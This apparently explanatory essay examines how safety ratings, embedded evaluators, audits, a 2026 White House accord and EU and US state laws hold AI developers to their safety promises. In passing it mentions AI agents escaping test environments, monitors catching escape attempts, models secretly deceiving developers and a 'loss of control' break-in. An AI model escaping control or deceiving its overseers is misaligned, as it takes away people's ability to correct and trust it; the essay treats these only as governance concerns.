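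Differences in national regulation also complicate the comparison. Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because the government regulates them in other ways, so the institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese regulation. The institute says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect that regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. A grade can therefore include credit for obeying the law as well as for keeping a promise.

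Mistral has objected that the index does not suit open models, whose weights anyone can download. The objection has some merit because one indicator measures whether a developer prevents others from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can restrict such training, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train the model on their own computers.

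Even so, openness explains little of Mistral's result. Mistral failed in five of the six areas, and if the institute dropped any one of them, its score would still be below 0.4, when a D− requires 0.7. A company can publish a safety framework whether or not it publishes its weights, and Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish a framework.

### Where different ratings agree

Four companies appear in both ratings, if Google and Google DeepMind count as one. Wang and colleagues ranked them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. About a year and a half later, the institute's experts used a very different method and ranked them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A 2024 review by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä for *MIT Technology Review* reached broadly similar conclusions to Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House commitments. She asked the first seven signatories what they had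 done, and six replied. As Wang and colleagues recount, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less evidence on information sharing and reporting by outsiders.

The agreement among the three assessments makes it less likely that the results merely reflect one team's odd choices. But all three rely heavily on what companies say about themselves, so a company that does its safety work badly but describes it well could score too high on all of them.

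## Whether individual ratings change what companies do

An AI company that gets an F for safety can carry on as before unless someone with influence over it notices the grade and reacts. That could be a large customer, an insurer, a regulator or an engineer it wants to hire. They have to reward a good grade, or penalise a bad one, by enough to justify the cost of improving. For the grade to make a difference, the company must also respond by working more safely, not only by publishing more documents.

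Suppose a developer gets a poor grade for protecting its model weights, and a bank threatens to cancel a $20 million contract unless the grade improves. The developer could spend $5 million on better security, or $200,000 on a report that describes its existing security more fully. If either would raise the grade, the developer will probably choose the report.

### Grades for nuclear plants

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, US nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Trout (2025) recounts in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the operators had come to see themselves as "hostages of each other", because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against them all.

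INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes engineers on loan from other operators and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 4. Between visits, INPO also collects data on equipment, power output and the number of mishaps, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). Managers at a station with three reactors can compare them with one another and with the rest of the industry. If INPO finds a large enough gap, it writes up an "area for improvement".

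The heads of the other operators see the grades, but the public does not. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported that chief executives had to attend a meeting about the plant evaluations. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the institute's president showing the assembled executives every plant's latest grade. Michael Morris, chairman of a company that owned dozens of power plants, said he always knew what was going on at its two nuclear reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

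A poor evaluation can also raise an operator's insurance costs. Operators can't buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) unless they belong to INPO, and Trout reports that INPO's inspections influence NEIL's premiums. NEIL is a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, so careful operators have a direct interest in making careless ones improve or pay more.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can revoke a plant's licence, stands behind both organisations. Trout cites a case in which INPO caused the dismissal of an operator's two top executives by leaking damaging information to the NRC. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls it unusual for an industry to oversee such an institute while also giving it "ample authority to bring pressure" on individual members. The chemical industry's association also had company-by-company figures, but in the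 early years of Responsible Care only a consultant saw them.

### How much of the improvement INPO can claim

American reactors improved after 1979. By the industry's own count, a typical reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns in 1980 and about one in 1990. Reactors produced around 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. Every company operating a US nuclear plant joined, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members as they did in the chemical industry. The NRC also imposed new requirements after the accident, including changes to control rooms and to the training of reactor operators. Emergency shutdowns fell most in the 1980s, when INPO's inspections and the new rules were both taking effect.

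The NRC also rated plants. An NRC study (1997) refers to a "Watch List" of plants that needed closer attention and a list of superior performers. The agency later adopted five performance levels and inspected plants more when their performance declined. The NRC (2012) reported that 99 of 104 reactors were performing at a high level, but those reactors had been under pressure from both organisations for decades.

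The later rise in output also has an economic explanation. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2012) studied the sale of almost half of US reactors to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. They found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance, mostly because reactors were out of service less often and for shorter periods. A reactor that runs more is not necessarily safer, though some of the same maintenance may improve both output and safety.

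INPO's inspectors have also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant while the damage was growing.

The evidence that INPO's grades got executives' attention is therefore better than the evidence that the grades made plants safer. The grades probably helped, since executives had the power to fix problems and several reasons to do so, but nobody can separate the effect of the grades from the effects of the inspections, the insurance and the regulator.

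### An insurer for AI companies

Trout considers INPO an unusually effective case of self-regulation and argues that AI developers need something similar, because a disaster at one developer could ruin the whole industry's reputation. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling made a similar argument for the oil industry, saying that chief executives could collectively pressure their peers.

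Trout also draws a lesson from the years before Three Mile Island. American Nuclear Insurers, an investor-owned company that sends engineers to inspect plants, already covered operators for harm to the public. From 1975, a federal law also made all operators share the cost of a very large accident at any plant. Yet operators set up neither INPO nor their own mutual insurer until after the meltdown. They would pay the shared cost only after a disaster, and a company could not reduce its share by being careful.

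He therefore proposes that governments require a few leading AI developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover against specified catastrophes. Developers could not meet this requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Ideally, they would form a mutual, which could borrow their engineers and use inspections to decide whom to cover and on what terms. If they refused, the government could make insurers provide the cover jointly.

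From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that premiums for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars would be roughly 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. For $300 million of cover, that is $18 million to $30 million, so a 20% discount for a good inspection would save $3.6 million to $6 million. That could pay for several security engineers, but it might not persuade a developer to delay a product worth billions.

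Trout accepts that insurers will find it hard to compare the risks of different developers' technology. They could still charge more when a model is used more widely, or refuse cover to a developer that lacked a particular safeguard. Nuclear inspectors had an easier task because reactors change slowly. Operators also had less reason to keep secrets from one another, since most American utilities were local monopolies in 1980. Trout names distrust between competitors and antitrust law among the obstacles for AI, and thinks the Frontier Model Forum is still very far from resembling INPO. He works for a company that insures AI products, though he says it did not fund the research.

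### What happens when outsiders publish a rating

INPO combined grades with several other pressures. Studies of public ratings and press releases come closer to isolating the effect of the information itself.

*How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) examined several hundred American companies. Some received their first environmental rating, without asking for it, when KLD, a rating agency for socially minded investors, expanded its coverage. Companies that got a poor rating went on to reduce their toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. The response was stronger where improvement was cheaper or the company had more to gain from it.

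The researchers measured emissions with government data, not KLD's later ratings, so a company could not appear to improve just by presenting itself better to KLD. But poorly rated companies may also have had more room to improve, or may already have been planning to. The expansion helps with this problem because KLD, not the companies, decided when the ratings would begin.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used an even better natural experiment. From 2009, the US workplace safety agency issued press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. An employer fined $41,000 probably differs little from one fined $39,000, except that the agency publicises the first employer's violations. Johnson compared what happened around employers on either side of the cutoff.

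After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Injuries also fell. Johnson calculated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Employers just below the cutoff also paid substantial fines, so the fines do not explain the difference.

These results seem to conflict with England's sugar programme, where published figures for leading brands achieved little. The difference may be that the audience in one case was workers and in the other was customers. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers feared a costly reaction from their workers, who had a personal interest in safety. Customers have less reason to punish a company for the sugar in a biscuit they like. AI developers compete for skilled staff, so employees could be an important audience for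 safety ratings, but only if they care about the ratings and are willing to leave.

### The dispute over restaurant grades

Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. Revenue rose about 5.7% at restaurants with an A but fell about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell 20% compared with the rest of California. The study became a standard example of how a simple grade can improve public health.

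In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that the reported health benefit did not hold up when they used more hospital data and a second source on illnesses. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began. They found the same apparent benefit when they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading.

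A comparison that starts in an unusually bad year can mislead. If a county normally has 100 cases and an outbreak raises the number to 125, a return to normal looks like a 20% improvement even if restaurants change nothing.

The challenge leaves open whether restaurants became cleaner in ways that did not affect hospital admissions. Higher inspection scores alone don't show that they did, because an inspector may hesitate to give a restaurant 89 points when 90 earns an A. Similarly, an AI company's rising grade is weak evidence of safer conduct unless something outside the rating, such as the number of serious incidents, also improves. Even then, the improvement may only reflect an unusually bad starting year.

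### Effort moves to what is scored

A rating can also make a company do worse at whatever the rating leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If working more on one task makes the others harder, a strong reward for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. One of their examples is that teachers paid according to pupils' test scores may neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking. If people would do some of every task anyway, a weak reward for the measured task, or none, can be better.

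Suppose the same specialists at an AI developer write up safety tests, which a rating scores, and guard model weights, which it doesn't. The cost of one more unit of either task equals the number of units already done of that task plus half the number done of the other. If a unit of either task is worth 3 to the company, it chooses 2 units of each, because another unit would then cost 2 + 1 = 3, which is what it is worth.

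Now suppose a rating raises the value of a unit of writing to 4.5. The company moves to 4 units of writing and 1 of security, where the next unit of writing costs 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 and the next unit of security costs 1 + 2 = 3. Its total safety effort has risen from 4 to 5, but its security effort has fallen from 2 to 1. The public is worse off if it values one unit of security more than two units of writing.

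A rating is most likely to draw effort away from unscored work when that work competes with scored work for the same people or money. This could happen to security, because the AI Safety Index leaves out how much companies invest in protecting model weights. The rating would not reduce security if separate teams handled it and the scored work, and neither task made the other harder. Some tasks even support each other, as when testing a model reveals a flaw that engineers then fix.

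Adding more indicators can reduce neglect of unscored work, but it does not stop companies from gaming the indicators, as carmakers did with emissions tests.

### Meeting the visible requirement and stopping there

In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) explain how a company can meet every visible requirement and still do too little to reduce harm. Their model has a vendor that sells an AI system and a customer, such as a hospital, that uses it. The vendor decides how easy the system is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. The customer sees these choices, then decides how closely to monitor the system.

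A regulator can penalise the vendor only if someone produces evidence of harm. Making the system easier to audit helps the vendor win customers up to a required minimum, but beyond that it mainly raises the risk of a penalty, so the vendor meets the minimum exactly. A customer that would find switching systems expensive has less use for evidence of problems and monitors less. The vendor is then less likely to be penalised, so it spends less on preventing harm. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance.

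In a worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing, and the best outcome for society is to reduce that chance to zero.

| Setting | Reduction in the chance of harm | Remaining chance |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is costly, no independent audit | 23 percentage points | 37% |
| Switching is easier, no independent audit | 33 points | 27% |
| Switching is easier, strong independent audit | 60 points | 0% |

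The vendor always does only the minimum required, so it is equally easy to audit in all three cases. A rating based only on that visible requirement would be the same whether the remaining chance of harm was 37% or zero.

In the model, raising the minimum level of auditability helps because it makes evidence easier to find. If that minimum doubled in the first case, the formulas imply that the vendor would cut the chance of harm by about 35 points instead of 23. This depends on the requirement giving outsiders real access, so a longer safety report that nobody can verify would not have the same effect.

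The model's numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real companies. The model includes only one vendor and leaves out reputation over time, which is one of the main ways a rating might change what a company does. Burnat and Davidson also warn that an audit can become a formality if the auditor depends on the company or has too little access.

### How AI companies' grades changed

The AI Safety Index offers a first chance to see what happens after AI companies receive a grade. Its Winter 2025 edition appeared in December 2025 and the next in July 2026. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the winter edition advised each company on how to improve its safety practices and its scores.

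Of the eight companies in both editions, one got a higher overall grade, four got lower grades and three kept the same grade. The last column of the table shows the smallest change in score consistent with the two grades, assuming the grade boundaries stayed the same.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Smallest possible change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | None |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | −0.02 |
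| Google DeepMind | C | C | None |
| Meta | D | D+ | +0.02 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | −0.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | None |
| xAI | D | F | −0.35 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | −0.53 |

Only xAI and DeepSeek clearly moved by a large amount. OpenAI's lower grade may reflect almost no change, and so may Meta's higher one.

Meta took steps that would deserve a better grade. The Future of Life Institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework, a bug bounty programme that covers catastrophic risks, and more internal and external testing. But the institute's reviewers say the new framework retreated from Meta's earlier commitments to pause.

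Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause less than three months after the winter edition. The reviewers criticised the change, but Anthropic kept its C+. The institute also says companies still rarely set numerical danger thresholds, a weakness it had pointed out in earlier editions.

Companies have responded to the index most clearly by answering its survey. Five took part in the winter edition, which Cumming presented as a win for transparency. Five also answered in 2026, including Meta, but xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition. No company appears to have said publicly that it changed a safety practice because of its grade. Companies may be reluctant to credit a critic, so their silence does not prove that the grades had no effect.

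### Why the changes do not show that the index works

Between the two editions, the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use to the index. Both count towards the grade for current harms, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. A drop of 0.12 points in that grade would be enough to explain OpenAI's lower overall grade. The new indicators could not explain DeepSeek's lower overall grade, because its grade for current harms would have had to fall by about 3.2 points, from roughly an A to its present D−.

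One of the seven experts was also new. If five experts grade an area, and the new one gives a company one grade point less than the previous member would have, the company's average for that area falls by 0.2. The experts may weigh the indicators differently from one edition to the next, or become stricter as models become more dangerous.

Events and disclosure can change a company's grades even if its safety work stays the same. In the winter edition, grades for current harms fell considerably, partly because of incidents involving ChatGPT. In 2026, the reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to create sexual images of real people, including children. The company's missing survey answers also gave the reviewers less to credit.

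Companies had reasons besides the ratings to improve. All five developers with safety frameworks published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. Meta might have rewritten its framework because of the law, its customers, its grade, or some combination of these. The two editions are also only about seven months apart, and a company may need longer than that to reorganise its safety work.

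The index grades nearly all the leading developers, so there is no similar group of ungraded companies to compare them with. A limited comparison is possible for Mistral, which entered the index in 2026. Researchers could track its safety practices before and after its first grade and compare them with those of similar developers that the index does not cover, much as Chatterji and Toffel did when KLD expanded its ratings. One company would not be enough for a firm conclusion, but the institute could add others at different times, choosing them at random from a list of suitable developers.

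## Audits and laws that hold each company to a shared promise

A developer that gets an F for safety may not have broken any promise. To show that a company has broken its part of a joint commitment, outsiders need access to the evidence and a requirement that applies to that particular company and is specific enough to test. If they publish their findings, customers and regulators can act on them, and a fine or a lost contract would give the company a reason to keep its word next time.

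A large fine achieves little if nobody outside the company can find out that it broke the rule. Publishing results also helps little if the promise is so vague that almost any result satisfies it.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence", which is the administration's new name for AI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord's central statement, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". A signatory therefore can't claim that safety is a job for the industry as a whole.

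Each company promised four layers of control. Internal controls monitor its models during training and use, and stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator also checks the controls, and an independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment. The company's monitors should notice, and if they don't, the internal team should find out why. If that team misses the fault, the auditor should notice, and the board committee should make sure that someone repairs it. This helps solve the problem of many hands within a company, because people at each layer can be asked what they did.

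But the Accord as signed set no deadline or penalty and did not require companies to publish their auditors' findings. Business Standard pointed out that it also set no common testing method or auditor. One company could invite its auditor in for four months while another had its auditor read policy documents for a week, and both could say they had kept their promise. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but Infosecurity Magazine reported that it created no new regulatory requirements.

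The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomed the Accord's flexibility, including companies' freedom to choose auditors without a government licensing scheme. It argued that audits could later help courts distinguish a reckless company from an unlucky one. But it asked who would decide whether a company's controls were "robust", whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and what would happen if a new developer refused to sign.

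According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced after a meeting on 3 December that each signatory would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, but they only "aim" to have a board committee meet by then.

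From January, outsiders can ask each of the six companies whether it has hired an auditor, and a company that hasn't will have missed a clear deadline. Outsiders still have no right to know what the auditor found.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and these promises are the best evidence of what an outside assessment might involve. Until recently, outsiders often tested only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

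Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, including Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers. The table compares the terms for two of these teams. The METR details come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report.

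| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo may talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Anthropic has given up its right to block reports | Two public reports |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
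| Explaining what is missing | METR may describe a redaction and say whether it was justified | Apollo may explain how redactions and other limits affect its conclusions |

Apollo's right to explain its limits matters because another term restricts what it can publish. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions an essential part of the agreement.

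The other three organisations at OpenAI have different tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether the company's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. METR plans to look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings. These differences may suit the tasks, but they make it hard to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, or even one assessment of OpenAI with another.

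Anthropic's arrangements with outside evaluators also vary, across three levels. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest level. Those at the lowest, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A statement that outside evaluators have examined Anthropic therefore means little unless it includes their level.

### A promise kept and a pledge missed

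OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted safety researcher Sydney Von Arx as saying that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors could ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

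OpenAI presented the assessments as support for its commitments under the Accord, ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thought the assessments plausibly met the Accord's terms but clearly fell short of Altman's pledge. He was still glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners and let them do valuable work.

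This is a recent example of how a joint promise can weaken an individual one. When critics ask about the stricter pledge its chief executive made, OpenAI can point to the shared text, which requires only some independent assessment. But it might have offered the same limited access without the Accord, and the pilot could still grow into what Altman promised.

Access to employees also depends on whether they feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, an evaluator allowed to interview anyone could still learn less than the written terms suggest.

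### Individual assessments with pooled results

Even when an assessor examines companies one by one, the public may see mostly a group result. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), founded in 2008, is an example from outside AI safety. Its members include technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics. The companies promise to protect free expression and privacy when governments demand censorship or users' data.

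Outside assessors review each company's procedures and how it handled particular government demands. GNI's board, which includes representatives of companies and other members, then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the shared principles and is improving over time.

GNI publishes some results by company. Its January 2014 report gave the outcome for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo by name, and its report on the 2018–19 round did the same for eleven companies. But every company passed both times, so outsiders learned little more from the named results than they would have from an average. The later report also described cases without identifying the companies involved, so readers couldn't tell which of the eleven had handled a demand badly.

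AI developers have tried a similar arrangement. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report covering them all, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

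Pooling results across companies may persuade cautious ones to take part, and an outside expert who has seen private evidence can give better advice even if the public never sees that evidence. But the company that most needs public pressure also benefits most from being reported on only as part of a group. METR's assessments at Anthropic should make it easier to attribute findings, because METR will publish results for one named company.

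### The EU code and the law behind it

In the European Union, a company that doesn't sign a shared commitment can still have legal duties on the same subject. The AI Act requires each provider of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties.

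Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. At least in Europe, this answers Cato's question about a developer that refuses to join.

Signatories of the safety chapter must send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each covered model. They must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless they can't find any or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Companies still set many of their own risk thresholds, but they have to justify them to an authority that can ask for more evidence.

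Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties against individual providers. It can demand documents, examine a model with the help of independent experts, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion, but only for its own violations.

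The public gets less information than the Commission. Under the code, companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A regulator may therefore know which company fell short without customers knowing.

### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. This makes the central promise of the Seoul summit a legal duty, even for companies that did not sign it. The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in about ten minutes, so bad publicity from a court case may matter more than the fine.

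Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework, and the law makes it harder to break that framework secretly. The company may still weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a major change. If a developer removes a promise to pause, the law then holds it only to the rest of its framework.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised, combined information from these reports each year. The state will know which company had each incident, but the public may see only the industry's total. A company could have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as a flaw that others could exploit, but that doesn't explain why its name should always stay secret after it has fixed the flaw.

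New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and publish annual reports. If those reports name companies and compare them, they could provide much of the information that California's incident reports leave out.

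Illinois will go further by requiring safety audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a developer follows its published policy before an incident or a whistleblower reveals that it doesn't. New California laws also set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation.

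### When a broken promise is deceptive

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences even if no AI law mentions it. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone.

The FTC has used this power before to enforce a shared commitment. Under a voluntary arrangement called Safe Harbor, American companies could receive personal data from Europe if they publicly declared that they followed a shared set of privacy principles. In January 2014, the FTC settled with twelve companies that had falsely claimed to hold a current certification, and it held each one responsible for its own false claim.

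An equally clear AI case would be a developer that told customers an independent auditor had checked its controls when it had not hired one. A claim to have "robust" controls would be much harder to disprove. Openly changing a policy is not necessarily deceptive, but it could be if the company kept advertising the old policy or had never intended to follow it.

Even a clear case may take years to cost the company money. The FTC accused Facebook in 2011 of breaking its privacy promises, and the case ended in an order about the company's future conduct. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for violating that order. A first FTC case over an AI safety promise would probably also lead to an order instead of a large fine.

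Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers. The FTC's chairman helps lead a government task force meant to keep the United States ahead in AI, which might make the agency less eager to pursue the leading American companies. States can act separately. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit concerns OpenAI's conduct, regardless of what the rest of the industry did.

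The table summarises how far each arrangement lets outsiders hold a single company to its promise.

| Arrangement | Who has the duty | What outsiders can test | Who gets access | What the public sees | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Each signatory | Whether it met the dates set in December; "robust" has no definition | An auditor the company chooses | No report required | None in the text |
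| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Whether METR gets the promised access | Six METR staff | METR's reports, with narrow redactions | Reputation |
| Pilot assessments at OpenAI | OpenAI | Whether it keeps to the terms agreed with each assessor | Four organisations, on different terms | Reports, with redactions | Reputation |
| GNI | Each member company | Good-faith effort and improvement | Outside assessors | A verdict for each company; some cases anonymous | Reputation and possible loss of membership |
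| EU AI Act and code | Each provider | Legal duties, with detailed guidance in the code | The Commission and its experts | Summaries where necessary | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Each large developer | Whether it published and followed its framework | State officials receive incident reports | Each framework; combined incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
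| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Each large developer | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | A state office | Annual reports by the office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's audit duty, from 2028 | Each covered developer | Whether an audit took place and what it found | An auditor | Nothing from required audits before 2028 | None for missing audits before 2028 |
| US deception law | The company that made the claim | Whether a specific claim was misleading | The FTC, which can demand documents | Public complaints and orders | Usually an order, then penalties for breaking it |

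### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

An auditor paid by the company it examines has a reason to be lenient, because it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess, but it pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation, and Tom's Guide reports that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they examine.

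There is good evidence that changing who chooses and pays auditors can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their emissions.

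AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and a regulator could assign each developer an auditor. An auditor's judgment about a model would be harder to recheck than a smoke measurement, and only a few organisations have the necessary skills. But a second team could repeat some tests, and the regulator could at least stop a developer from replacing its auditor because it disliked the result.

Non-profit evaluators with independent funding avoid part of the problem. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it still needs companies to give it access, and a developer that dislikes one report can offer worse access next time. A legal right of access would remove that pressure.

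### Audits that check too little

An honest auditor can also miss serious problems if the audit standard is weak, which may be why outside certification of chemical companies had no clear effect. A weak audit of an AI company might confirm only that it has a policy for monitoring its agents. A stronger one would simulate 100 escape attempts and count how many the monitors caught. METR has already tested OpenAI's monitoring, so audits of performance are possible.

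Audit methods are still immature. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of the researchers later said the agents' work was often wrong or missing key details. A company could pass such an investigation because the investigators had too little time to find what was wrong.

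OpenAI argues that its pilot assessments will help establish best practices, and the Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The signatories have the expertise to do this, but they would also be deciding how strictly others examine them. The meetings also carry a legal risk, because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A public authority that set minimum audit standards would reduce both problems, provided it could hire people who understood the technology.

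### Whether enforcement discourages promises

Companies may promise less if they can be punished for breaking a promise but not for staying silent. Suppose a promise would earn a developer customer trust worth $5 million, and there is a 20% chance that the developer will break the promise and be caught. If the penalty is $20 million, the expected cost is $4 million, so the developer makes the promise. Raising the penalty to $40 million doubles the expected cost to $8 million, so the developer doesn't make it.

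A law can change this by also penalising developers that publish no safety framework. If the penalty were $4 million, publishing nothing would cost the developer more than the $3 million it expects to lose by making the promise. California's law works roughly this way, because a large developer can't avoid the duty to follow a framework by refusing to publish one.

The developer could instead write a promise so vague that it is almost impossible to break. If this reduced its chance of a penalty from 20% to 5%, the expected cost would fall from $8 million to $2 million. The vague promise might also earn it nearly as much trust as a strict one. Lawmakers can limit this by specifying what every promise must contain. The EU's code does this in much more detail than California's law, which lets each company decide most of what its own safety framework contains.
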